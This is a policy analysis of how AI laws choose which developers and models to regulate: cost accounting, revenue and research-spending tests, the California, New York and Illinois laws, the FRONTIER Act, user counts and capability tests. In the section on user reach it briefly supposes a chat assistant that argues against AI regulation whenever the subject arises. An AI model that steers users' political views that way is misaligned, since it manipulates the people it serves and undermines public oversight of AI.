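A developer applying a $100 million threshold has to decide which expenses to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting money and computing operations. The three researchers want rules that are practical and hard to game, and that don't discourage safety work. Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and funds the other two.

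Casper and colleagues' main principle is to count everything a developer spends on a project's data, computing and testing, but not staff or hardware purchases. The count includes failed runs, discarded versions, and any "teacher" model the developer trained to distil another. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The developer reported direct costs of under $6 million for V3, which left out the cost of training R1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving discarded branches out of the count, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole.

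Casper and colleagues allow two exclusions. A developer does not have to count what someone else spent on a model or dataset that it downloaded for free, because such costs are often impossible to trace and anyone else could use the same material. A company could abuse this by publishing its own half-finished model, downloading it again and treating the earlier work as free. They therefore suggest that regulators might still count the cost of anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began.

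The other exclusion is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of training data or testing for national security risks. If that work counted, a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to skip it. But much safety training also makes a model more useful, and developers may be tempted to label ordinary work as safety work. They would have to justify each exclusion in an itemised report that an auditor could check. In the same report, they would explain any estimates, which Casper and colleagues allow where exact figures are unavailable.

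The cost of owned chips also depends on how a company spreads the purchase price over time. A company that wrote its chips off over six years instead of three would report half the annual cost. Casper and colleagues barely discuss this, though they allow estimates based on the market value of computing. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required all computing to be priced at cloud rates, whether the developer rented or owned its chips. The total still depends on which rate is used. A run of 50 million chip-hours costs $75 million at $1.50 an hour and $150 million at $3, the two ends of Denain and Wu's price range. The RAISE Act's reference to "published" prices would at least have kept developers from using private discounts.

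How costs are counted can determine whether the law covers a model. Suppose computing has become cheaper, so that 10^26 operations cost $75 million, and a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations in its final run. The invented figures below compare New York's original rule with the one Casper and colleagues propose.

| Expense | Amount | Final run only (New York) | Whole project (Casper and colleagues) |
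|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| Experiments and discarded runs | $60 million | Not counted | $60 million |
| Teacher model trained in-house | $25 million | Not counted | $25 million |
| Text bought from human writers | $10 million | Not counted | $10 million |
| Tests done only to reduce risk | $5 million | Not counted | Excluded |
| Free open model used to filter data | $40 million, paid by its maker | Not counted | Excluded |
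| **Total** | | **$90 million** | **$185 million** |

The model exceeds 10^26 operations under either rule, so coverage depends on the dollar condition. The developer is not covered if only the final run counts, but its spending is well over $100 million if the whole project counts.

Real projects could differ by more than this. If a developer divided its spending on a single model as OpenAI and MiniMax divided their research computing budgets, $100 million of total computing would include a final run of about $10 million to $23 million, or less than 10^25 operations at the mid-range 2026 price. A legislature that wanted to count the whole project and still spare small developers would need a threshold several times higher than $100 million. It would also need a rule for experiments that contribute to several models. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable.

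Casper and colleagues would also let either the compute figure or the dollar figure trigger duties by itself. Under the two bills, a model had to exceed both figures, so a developer could escape the main test by staying under either one. A developer can use less compute by paying people to write training data, or spend less money by having a machine generate it, and separate triggers would catch both. But the dollar figure would no longer protect small developers as the price of compute falls, because exceeding the compute figure would be enough to cover them. To protect them, regulators would have to follow Casper and colleagues' remaining principle and revise the thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

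### Models built from other people's work

The most serious objection to cost thresholds is that many developers don't build a model from scratch. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) ask what a model cost if one company spent $10 million fine-tuning it and another had spent $40 million on the original training. The answer could be $10 million or $50 million, and the original developer may never have published its costs, or may not fully know them if it too started from someone else's model. In a later conversation, Appenzeller compared the problem to asking what the free operating system Linux cost, after thousands of companies had contributed to it over decades. Both authors work for a16z, which invests in the startups they want to exempt, and the firm's summary of the conversation calls total training cost "nearly impossible to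 measure".

Their most extreme example is a small model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 70B on about a million worked solutions generated by a DeepSeek model. They put the cost of the final run at under $1,000 and the cost of all the research behind it, including Meta's, at close to $1 billion. The $1,000 figure looks low. At $2 a chip-hour and the speed used earlier to price training runs, it pays for only about 1,700 tokens per solution, and written-out reasoning is often longer. But even if the final run cost $10,000, the research would have cost about 100,000 times as much.

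This shows that "training cost" has no single meaning, but a law can define it. SB 1047 counted only the fine-tuner's own computing, and Casper and colleagues exclude free open models. Under either rule, if the original model was free and open, the first company's cost is $10 million, which it can find in its own accounts. The objection applies only to a law that makes developers count what others spent. Under the simpler rule, however, a powerful model can have a very low official cost, which is why New York set a separate threshold for distillation.

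Compute thresholds raise the same question, as Appenzeller himself points out. The amended New York law (New York State Senate, 2026), like California's, adds the operations used in later training to those of the original run. It seems to define a frontier developer by how much computing that developer itself has used or intends to use, which would exclude most companies that fine-tune other people's models. Cooley nevertheless advises such companies to check whether the law applies to them.

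Dollars are easier to count than operations when a developer buys something from outside. A developer that pays another company for a model's answers and trains on them may not know how many operations went into producing them, but the invoice shows what it paid. Counting operations, however, avoids arguments about prices. A regulator doesn't have to decide which cloud rates to average or on what date, and a count of 10^26 operations is the same whether the developer owns its chips or rents them.

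## The case for measuring the company: revenue and research spending

A model's development cost is hard to calculate when several companies have contributed to it, and it does not show how much money the latest developer has. A company-level threshold avoids both problems because it depends on the developer's size, not on any single model. Legislators and researchers have proposed two measures of size. The first is revenue, the money a company takes in from customers, and the three American state laws apply their heavier duties according to it. The second is research spending, the money a company puts into developing AI, and recent federal proposals use it at least in part. A company can be large by one measure and small by the other. A young laboratory may spend billions of dollars on research before it sells anything, while a supermarket chain may have billions in revenue and do hardly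 any AI research.

### Revenue as a sign of who can pay

Appenzeller and Perault argue for revenue thresholds over cost thresholds because small teams build expensive AI models. In construction, by contrast, expensive buildings usually have large builders, so a city could use cost to tell large builders from small ones. Investors give a small AI team a great deal of money so that it can keep up with bigger rivals in training, and a law that counts operations or training costs would then treat the team like those rivals. Appenzeller and Perault work for a16z, which invests in such teams.

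A developer earns revenue only after it has built a model, turned it into a product and found customers. By then, Appenzeller and Perault argue, it can afford lawyers and accountants. Revenue is also easy to measure, because most companies already report it to investors or tax authorities, and nobody has to work out who paid for which stage of a model's training.

Appenzeller and Perault present the revenue threshold as part of a shift from regulating how companies develop AI to regulating how people use it. A threshold can't bring about that shift by itself, since it determines only who has duties. California's SB 53 uses revenue to identify large developers, but it still regulates development, because it requires them to explain how they test and secure their models.

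Appenzeller and Perault warn that a low revenue threshold would still cover young startups, whose sales may be substantial but whose costs are extremely high. They criticise a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold for this reason. As possible alternatives, they mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold and a federal competition bill with a $550 billion cutoff. But even the Texas threshold would exempt Anthropic, one of the leading developers of advanced AI, whose revenue in late 2026 was running at about $67 billion a year.

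### How three states combine compute with revenue

In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue condition to SB 53's definition of a large developer, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September legislators had raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

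As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use the same two tests. In all three laws, revenue can only add duties for a company that has already passed the compute threshold, so a company without such a model has no duties under them, whatever its revenue.

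| | Any developer above 10^26 operations | Added duties above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Transparency report with basic facts about each new model | Summaries of risk assessments in that report; a safety framework, which the developer must follow and review yearly |
| Reports to the state | Serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Summaries of the risks of using models internally, normally every three months |
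| Registration | None | Disclosure statement and a share of the costs or a fee, in New York and Illinois |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly in Illinois from 2028 |
| Fines | None in California or New York | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York |

In Illinois, a company that first passes the revenue threshold after the audits begin has 90 days before its audit duty starts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result of the audit.

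An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes SB 53's combination of tests as a way to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies. At 2026 prices, though, the revenue test mostly lightens the duties of well-funded companies with few sales, because a company that pays for a training run of 10^26 operations without much revenue has usually raised the money from investors. The test would protect companies that are small in the ordinary sense only if computing became cheap enough for them to reach 10^26 operations.

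The lower tier also has little enforcement. In California and New York, a smaller developer that fails to publish its transparency report or report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. California does let employees sue if a developer of any size punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger.

### Spending as a measure of size

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, regardless of which models they have. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and now works at OpenAI, which any such law would cover.

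Part of the case for measuring the company is that training compute is getting harder to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count the computing used when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, and whether to count work lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, they also have to decide how much of its daily operation is training. Each of these questions has several reasonable answers, and states might choose different ones, leaving the same model covered in one state and exempt in another. A company's total spending on AI research includes most of these activities, so a law that uses the total can avoid most of these questions.

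They also point to risks that don't come from any single model. A careless developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only together, if one is a highly capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a much weaker model that has that knowledge.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug manufacturers. Once a drug has left the factory, its manufacturer's actions seldom make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, which is why American law regulates banks largely as companies. They argue that AI is similar to banking because a widely used model constantly faces new kinds of attack, and its safety depends on its developer's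 continuing care.

The comparison supports regulating how a company behaves, but it doesn't show which companies to cover, since a small developer can also lose a secret or hire a saboteur. To choose which companies to cover, Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on the high cost of the most advanced systems. By their count, only five to ten American companies were producing such systems in 2025.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work on models trained on extensive, diverse data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks and reasoning at least about as well as a typical person. The definition has no compute condition, so a company can't avoid coverage by keeping each of its models small.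 The wording is meant as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another figure or count only spending on computing.

They expect such a threshold to need revising less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models. The same companies may stay in the lead, but their budgets have grown quickly. Anthropic now spends $1 billion on compute and infrastructure about every nine days, although part of that goes to serving customers. As budgets grow, a fixed threshold of $1 billion a year will cover more companies that are well behind the leaders.

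A threshold based on research spending will not cover small companies, however cheap computing becomes. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $250 million on research computing in the year that Denain and Wu studied, and even with wages added, both would probably have been far below the $1 billion threshold. A spending threshold may therefore stop identifying frontier companies while still exempting those with modest budgets.

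### The federal proposals

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill from July 2026, counts both revenue and spending. Its sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its two upper tiers also depend on the revenue and AI development spending of the developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

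| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties, added to those of the tier below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No condition | No condition | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and fees, reports on internal use |
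| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the licensed organisation has the much larger job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough. Smaller developers have lighter duties, but any frontier developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer.

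Over three years, $50 million in revenue averages about $17 million a year, while $1 billion in spending averages about $333 million. The spending condition therefore mostly determines which companies fall in the middle tier, and the revenue condition mainly exempts companies that have hardly begun selling. The bill recalculates both totals on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company can move up a tier within the year. Under the state laws, its revenue for one year counts only from the following January.

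The bill counts any amount a company pays for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", whether the company expenses it at once or over several years. A developer therefore can't shrink its total by writing off its chips more slowly. Unlike the count that Casper and colleagues propose, the total includes work done only to reduce risks, though a $1 billion threshold would probably discourage little of that work. The definition is less clear about chips that train models for part of the day and serve customers for the rest, because the company has to decide how much of their cost is "attributable" to development.

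A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation but could not lower them. That would help keep the law from spreading to smaller companies, but if a dangerous model became cheap to develop, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on the same matters. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those this provision targets.

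The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, would cover developers that have trained models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic meets both the revenue and spending conditions. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

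The compute threshold in Anthropic's proposal, which the investor David Sacks has attacked, is a tenth of the American states' figure, but the company test excludes many of the developers that the lower threshold would otherwise cover. A company like MiniMax, which could afford a run of 10^25 operations, might have to meet the EU's full duties, but it would have none under the proposal until it passed one of the two dollar figures. Because the proposal has no lower tier, a developer below both figures has no duties, even if its model took 10^26 operations and would require a transparency report in California.

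Once a developer is covered, Anthropic's proposal follows Ball and Ramakrishnan more closely than SB 53 does. The developer's twice-yearly risk report would have to cover every model it offers to outsiders, including small ones, whereas SB 53's safety framework applies only to models above the compute threshold.

Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page federal draft bill that circulated online in October. The bill has two tiers, a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a $500 million revenue test. The link to Anthropic rests on a Politico Pro report that Rijo had not seen, and the draft never names the company. The draft is unfinished, with an empty findings section and several penalties left blank.

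### What "and" and "or" do to coverage

A rule that requires companies to meet two conditions misses every company that either condition misses. If meeting one is enough, the rule misses only the companies that both conditions miss, but it also covers every company that either one covers by mistake.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act but sees a loophole in its top tier, which requires a company to meet both the revenue and the research spending thresholds. A research venture could spend well over $10 billion and still avoid the strictest duties because it had no revenue yet. King would place a company in the top tier if it met either threshold.

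The invented companies below show what that change would do. Each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its yearly figures have stayed the same for three years. Every company except the retailer earns all its revenue from AI, and the retailer earns none from it.

| Company (yearly revenue; yearly AI spending) | State laws | Ball and Ramakrishnan | FRONTIER Act | FRONTIER Act with King's "or" | Anthropic |
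|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory ($0; $4 billion) | Lighter duties | Covered | Lowest tier | Very large | Covered |
| Retailer ($30 billion; $300 million) | Heavier duties | Not covered | Lowest tier | Very large | Not covered |
| Growing startup ($100 million; $400 million) | Lighter duties | Not covered | Large | Large | Not covered |
| New startup ($10 million; $200 million) | Lighter duties | Not covered | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
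| Established AI company ($5 billion; $8 billion) | Heavier duties | Covered | Very large | Very large | Covered |

King's bill places a company in the top tier if it meets either the revenue or the spending threshold. This moves the laboratory to the top tier, as intended, but also the retailer, because the bill counts revenue from every source, including groceries. The retailer would then have to pay a licensed organisation to assess its AI safety continually, although it spends less on AI than the growing startup does. Congress could avoid this by counting only AI revenue, as Anthropic proposes, or by dropping revenue from the top tier and relying on spending.

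The growing startup is "large" under the FRONTIER Act but not under any of the other rules in the table. The Act counts spending over three years, so the startup's $400 million a year passes the $1 billion threshold. The proposals by Anthropic and by Ball and Ramakrishnan apply the same figure to a single year, which leaves the startup below their thresholds.

### Revenue that arrives after the risk

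A laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally before it has any customers. The legal publication Lawfare notes that SB 53 requires companies to publish basic information about their models even before they earn revenue. This only partly answers the objection, because the transparency report is due when the developer makes a model available to others, and only large developers must send the state summaries of the risks of internal use. A laboratory without revenue that kept its best model to itself would have to report serious incidents, protect staff who raise concerns and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state how it had assessed the model.

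A spending test answers this objection well, since a company has to spend money on a model before the model can do any harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version can apply even before training begins, because it counts planned spending. But a regulator would find planned spending harder to check than past spending, and a company close to the threshold might set its plan just below it, at $990 million, to avoid being covered. The FRONTIER Act loses much of the advantage of a spending test because it also requires revenue.

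Appenzeller and Perault complain that training costs treat investors' money as a sign of size, and they would object to a spending test for the same reason. The objection has some force at $100 million, which a startup might raise and commit almost entirely to training, but little at $1 billion a year. If compliance cost a company with that research budget $5 million a year, for example, it would equal half a percent of the budget.

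California may soon reconsider its test, since the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. Research spending fits the law's aim of covering "well-resourced" developers at least as well as revenue does. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

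### Revenue that has nothing to do with AI

SB 53 counts a company's revenue from all sources. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary written before the law passed, cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. Any of them that trained its own frontier model would have the heavier duties, which gives these companies a reason to license a model instead.

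Far fewer than 9,100 companies would be affected, because a company would also have to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to be covered. The commentary itself predicts that almost all companies outside the AI industry will license models, because building one is expensive and difficult. A retailer that did train a frontier model could also pay for compliance, so covering it would be consistent with a law meant to exempt only companies that can't afford to comply.

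The same commentary warns that a revenue threshold creates a cliff, since a company with $501 million in revenue has duties that a company with $499 million does not. It compares this to France's fifty-employee threshold, which it says distorts how firms grow. The incentive to stay below $500 million seems weak, however. If the heavier duties cost $2 million a year, again for illustration, they would take 0.4 percent of revenue, and few companies would turn customers away to avoid that.

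Counting only AI revenue solves the retailer's problem, but that revenue can be hard to separate from the rest. A company that sells access to a model knows what it earns from AI, but one that adds AI to its search engine or office software without raising the price does not. A law would have to give the second company a method for dividing its revenue.

A test based on AI spending also excludes a retailer's grocery sales, but it requires the law to define AI. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on all kinds of AI, so the retailer's total might include spending on warehouse robots. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on research into general-purpose models, which is closer to the purpose of these laws but leaves more room for argument about what a project is for.

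### Where the company ends

If a law counted only the revenue of the legal entity that trains a model, a corporation could escape a revenue threshold by putting its AI researchers in a subsidiary with no sales. The state laws prevent this by adding the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, whether directly or through other companies. The FRONTIER Act also adds affiliates, but its definition mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it excludes a parent company that owns the developer directly, which is presumably a drafting mistake.

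Control is an imperfect guide to a developer's resources. If a large company buys a twenty-person laboratory with a frontier model, the laboratory takes on the heavier duties, which is reasonable if the new owner pays for compliance. A cloud company may own a third of a startup and supply its chips without controlling it. The cloud company's revenue then doesn't count, even though the startup depends on its money. A large company could also pay an exempt startup to train a model for it. *More on SB 53* warns about this arrangement for thresholds in general.

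Measuring spending instead of revenue does not remove these problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text refers to an "individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates, so a corporation might split a $1.5 billion research budget between two subsidiaries and keep each below $1 billion. They recognise elsewhere that a law may need to treat closely related companies as a group. Free computing from a partner is another problem, because the FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", and a startup may have paid nothing for its computing credits.

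### Small developers with influential models

Bommasani and colleagues warned that developer-level thresholds may miss companies that are small by ordinary business measures but build influential models. *More on SB 53*, which opposes the law, similarly argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a lean startup trained it. The state laws partly address this by giving every developer above the compute threshold some duties, though not the duty to publish a safety framework.

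A spending test addresses the warning about a startup with few employees, no revenue and billions of dollars from investors, but it would miss a developer that gets strong results cheaply, as DeepSeek appears to have done. Covering companies that meet either a spending or a revenue threshold would help only if that developer also had high revenue. Lowering the spending threshold far enough would cover the developer, but also many startups whose models pose no threat. To tell them apart, a regulator needs evidence of what their models can do or how many people use them.

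## The case for counting users or testing capabilities

User and capability thresholds are more directly related to the harms that lawmakers want to prevent than thresholds based on compute, spending or revenue. But neither depends on whether the developer can afford to comply, so both can cover very small companies.

### Harm that grows with reach

The argument for counting users is that some small harms add up across many people. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the example of a chat assistant that argues against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up. One such conversation hardly matters, but millions could shift public opinion. If a model seriously misleads one user in 10,000 each month, it misleads 100 people when it has a million users and 4,500 when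 it has 45 million.

A model doesn't have to be advanced to cause harm through wide use, so training compute is a poor guide to that harm. Röttger and colleagues concede that wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they think its harms are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophes are.

Catastrophic misuse is different because a single user can cause it. More users make it more likely that one is malicious, but a model with a million users probably has some malicious ones already, so a hundred times as many users doesn't mean a hundred times the risk. A model with very few users can also be dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding security flaws for general release and gave it only to selected partners, so a threshold of several million users would not have covered it. According to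 the law firm Cravath's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), Anthropic announced that the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

### Three ways to count users

| Rule | What counts | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly users of a platform or search engine in the EU | 45 million | After designation, risk assessments, outside audits, data access for researchers |
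| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU to whom a model is available | 10,000 | A presumption of high market impact, which the Commission weighs when it decides whether to designate the model |
| Ball's draft US bill | People in the US who log in or send a request through a programming interface, averaged over 12 months | 25 million | A published description of how the model should behave, if minors may foreseeably use the product |

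The user threshold in the Digital Services Act equals about a tenth of the EU's population. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the Act's drafters chose a share of the population over revenue because the harms grow with reach. The Commission must adjust the figure if the population grows or shrinks by at least 5 percent (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Services publish their own user numbers and update them at least every six months. Once the Commission designates a service, the company has four months to comply, and the Commission revokes the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year (European Commission guidance). A company with fewer than 50 employees gets no exemption.

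ChatGPT passed the threshold long before it had any of these duties. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). That was 2.7 times the threshold, but it was unclear whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 and the duties will apply by January 2027, 15 months after OpenAI's disclosure.

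By the time of the designation, the count had reached 159.1 million. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that this included only people who used the search function, a fraction of ChatGPT's users in the EU. Much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search, and it is unclear whether the Commission could designate the chat function alone. A chatbot without a search function might have just as many users without meeting the threshold.

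The AI Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, applies to models rather than services. Its Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider before it designates a model that has not met the compute threshold. One is the model's impact on the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access to it. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure. Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't create any duties by itself, because the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model. A small company could easily reach that number. If it charged each business $20 a month for access to a general-purpose model, 10,000 customers would bring in $2.4 million a year, less than half a percent of the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws.

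*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal bill, uses different measures for different duties. A developer with 25 million monthly users would have to publish a "model behavior specification", including the measures it takes to protect minors. A developer of a language model designed mainly for children would have to do so however few users it had. A developer that had spent $1 billion on advanced AI research over three years would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which would have to cover even models it uses only internally. This division makes sense, since protecting children matters most for popular products, while a catastrophe could come from a model that the public has never used and that a threshold based on users would therefore miss.

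Averaging users over 12 months keeps a brief surge from triggering duties, but it also delays them for a product that becomes popular quickly. If a new service had 40 million users from its first month, its 12-month average would pass 25 million in the eighth month. Ball would then give the developer 120 days, so the specification could come a year after launch.

### Where user counts fail

If a law counts users separately for each model, the count has to start again after each new model's release. When a company replaces the model behind a popular chatbot, the new model can go from no public users to 100 million in a day. Counting users of the service avoids this problem but doesn't show which model they are using.

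Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to count. The developer usually can't see who uses them, and download counts are a poor substitute, because a person may download a model and never run it, while a company may download it once and serve a million people. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads for this reason, along with "likes", news coverage and search volume. They also reject surveys, because few people know which version of a model they are using.

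Under the proposal, anyone who makes a model available would report how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests that month, through a website, an app or a programming interface. This would include companies that host other developers' models. A regulator would then add up the reports for each model. Counting only programming-interface customers would understate the number of users, because one customer may be a company whose own app has a million users. That company would therefore have to report its users too.

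The total would count some people twice, which Röttger and colleagues expect to make little difference. They leave out people who run a model privately for themselves. They suggest that hosts start reporting at some thousands of users, which they expect would involve hundreds of companies. They also suggest counting a model's reach toward its systemic risk only when it affects millions of people.

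This would make it possible to count an open model's users, but some small companies would have to file monthly reports. It could also give the original developer duties because of other companies' customers. If a five-person laboratory publishes a model for free and 200 companies each serve it to 15,000 people, the model has three million users. The laboratory earns nothing from them and has no record of who they are.

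A developer that serves its own users must have some money to answer their requests. Even at one cent per user per month, serving 45 million users would cost $5.4 million a year. A small team with a popular free product therefore probably has investors or advertisers, but it may still have far fewer lawyers than a large company. For open models, user numbers are no guide to the developer's resources, because the hosts pay for the computing.

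The number of users can also be a poor guide to how many people a model affects. If a thousand officials use a model to decide who receives welfare benefits, the model has a thousand users but may affect millions of people. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count the type of use as part of a model's impact. Röttger and colleagues don't count people who encounter only a model's output as users, because otherwise nearly everyone on the internet would be a user of the major models.

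Even an accurate count of users may trigger the wrong duties. The EU's code of practice, which describes how developers can comply with the AI Act, concentrates on dangerous capabilities. Guarding a weak but popular model against theft does little to stop it from spreading stereotypes. Röttger and colleagues think most of the duties in the code's third draft were general enough to apply to bias as well. But they acknowledge that a criterion based only on reach would burden more companies and might draw attention away from the most dangerous models.

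### Testing for the danger itself

A capability threshold can directly target the abilities that worry lawmakers. For example, a lawmaker who fears that AI will help criminals attack hospital computers can require tests of whether a model finds and exploits software flaws. Two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in this ability, and a newer model may match an older one with less compute. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders can also repeat a test to check a developer's results. They call thresholds based on such tests promising, but say it is still unclear which tests are trustworthy enough.

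The EU formally defines its systemic-risk category by capability. The category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory text, defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The recital describes training compute as one approximation of capability, which benchmarks should supplement. The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the official text as of July 2026, sets out the procedure for classifying models in this category.

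1. **Presumption.** A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities.
2. **Notice.** The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will pass it.
3. **Rebuttal.** With the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
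4. **Decision.** If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model remains in the category.
5. **Designation.** The Commission may add a model that the presumption doesn't cover, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.
6. **Reassessment.** The developer of a designated model may ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons.

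Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the developer bears the burden of proof in a rebuttal. The developer may also have to give notice before training is complete. If it sends its arguments with that early notice, it can't yet support them with tests of the finished model, so it has to rely on forecasts, smaller versions or the model's intended purpose.

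The EU could use designation to cover a small developer whose model took little compute. Besides the number of users, the Annex XIII criteria include the model's size, its training data, the estimated cost of training and its benchmark results. The European Commission also mentions access to tools, since a model that can run programs or browse the web can do more than one that only writes text. The annex gives no formula for combining these criteria. That makes them hard to evade, but a startup can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

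The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission). It therefore doesn't have to rely on the developer's own tests, which matters for small developers because the Commission can do testing that they couldn't afford.

The EU's definition is relative to the most advanced models, so it adjusts as they improve without any change to the law. But a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models appear. A definition based on specific dangers would keep that model in scope, though it might cover more and more ordinary models as they improved.

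### The June 2026 order and the call for a new definition

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses capability tests rather than a compute threshold to decide which AI models it covers. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Because the tests concern only hacking, a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at finding software flaws would not qualify.

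The order tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order imposes no duties on developers and states that it authorises no mandatory licence or approval for new models. It therefore uses tests to classify models, but not to decide who has legal duties.

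Other laws can still compel developers to act. Ten days after the order, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, a more guarded public model, because the government had directed it, on national security grounds, to end foreign access. The government lifted those restrictions on 30 June, according to Cravath.

Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on particular questions, and avoids publishing a guide to useful attacks. But it also means a developer can't run the tests itself to find out whether its model qualifies. That matters little while the framework is voluntary. If duties depended on the result, a small company might have to wait for the government to answer before it could plan a release.

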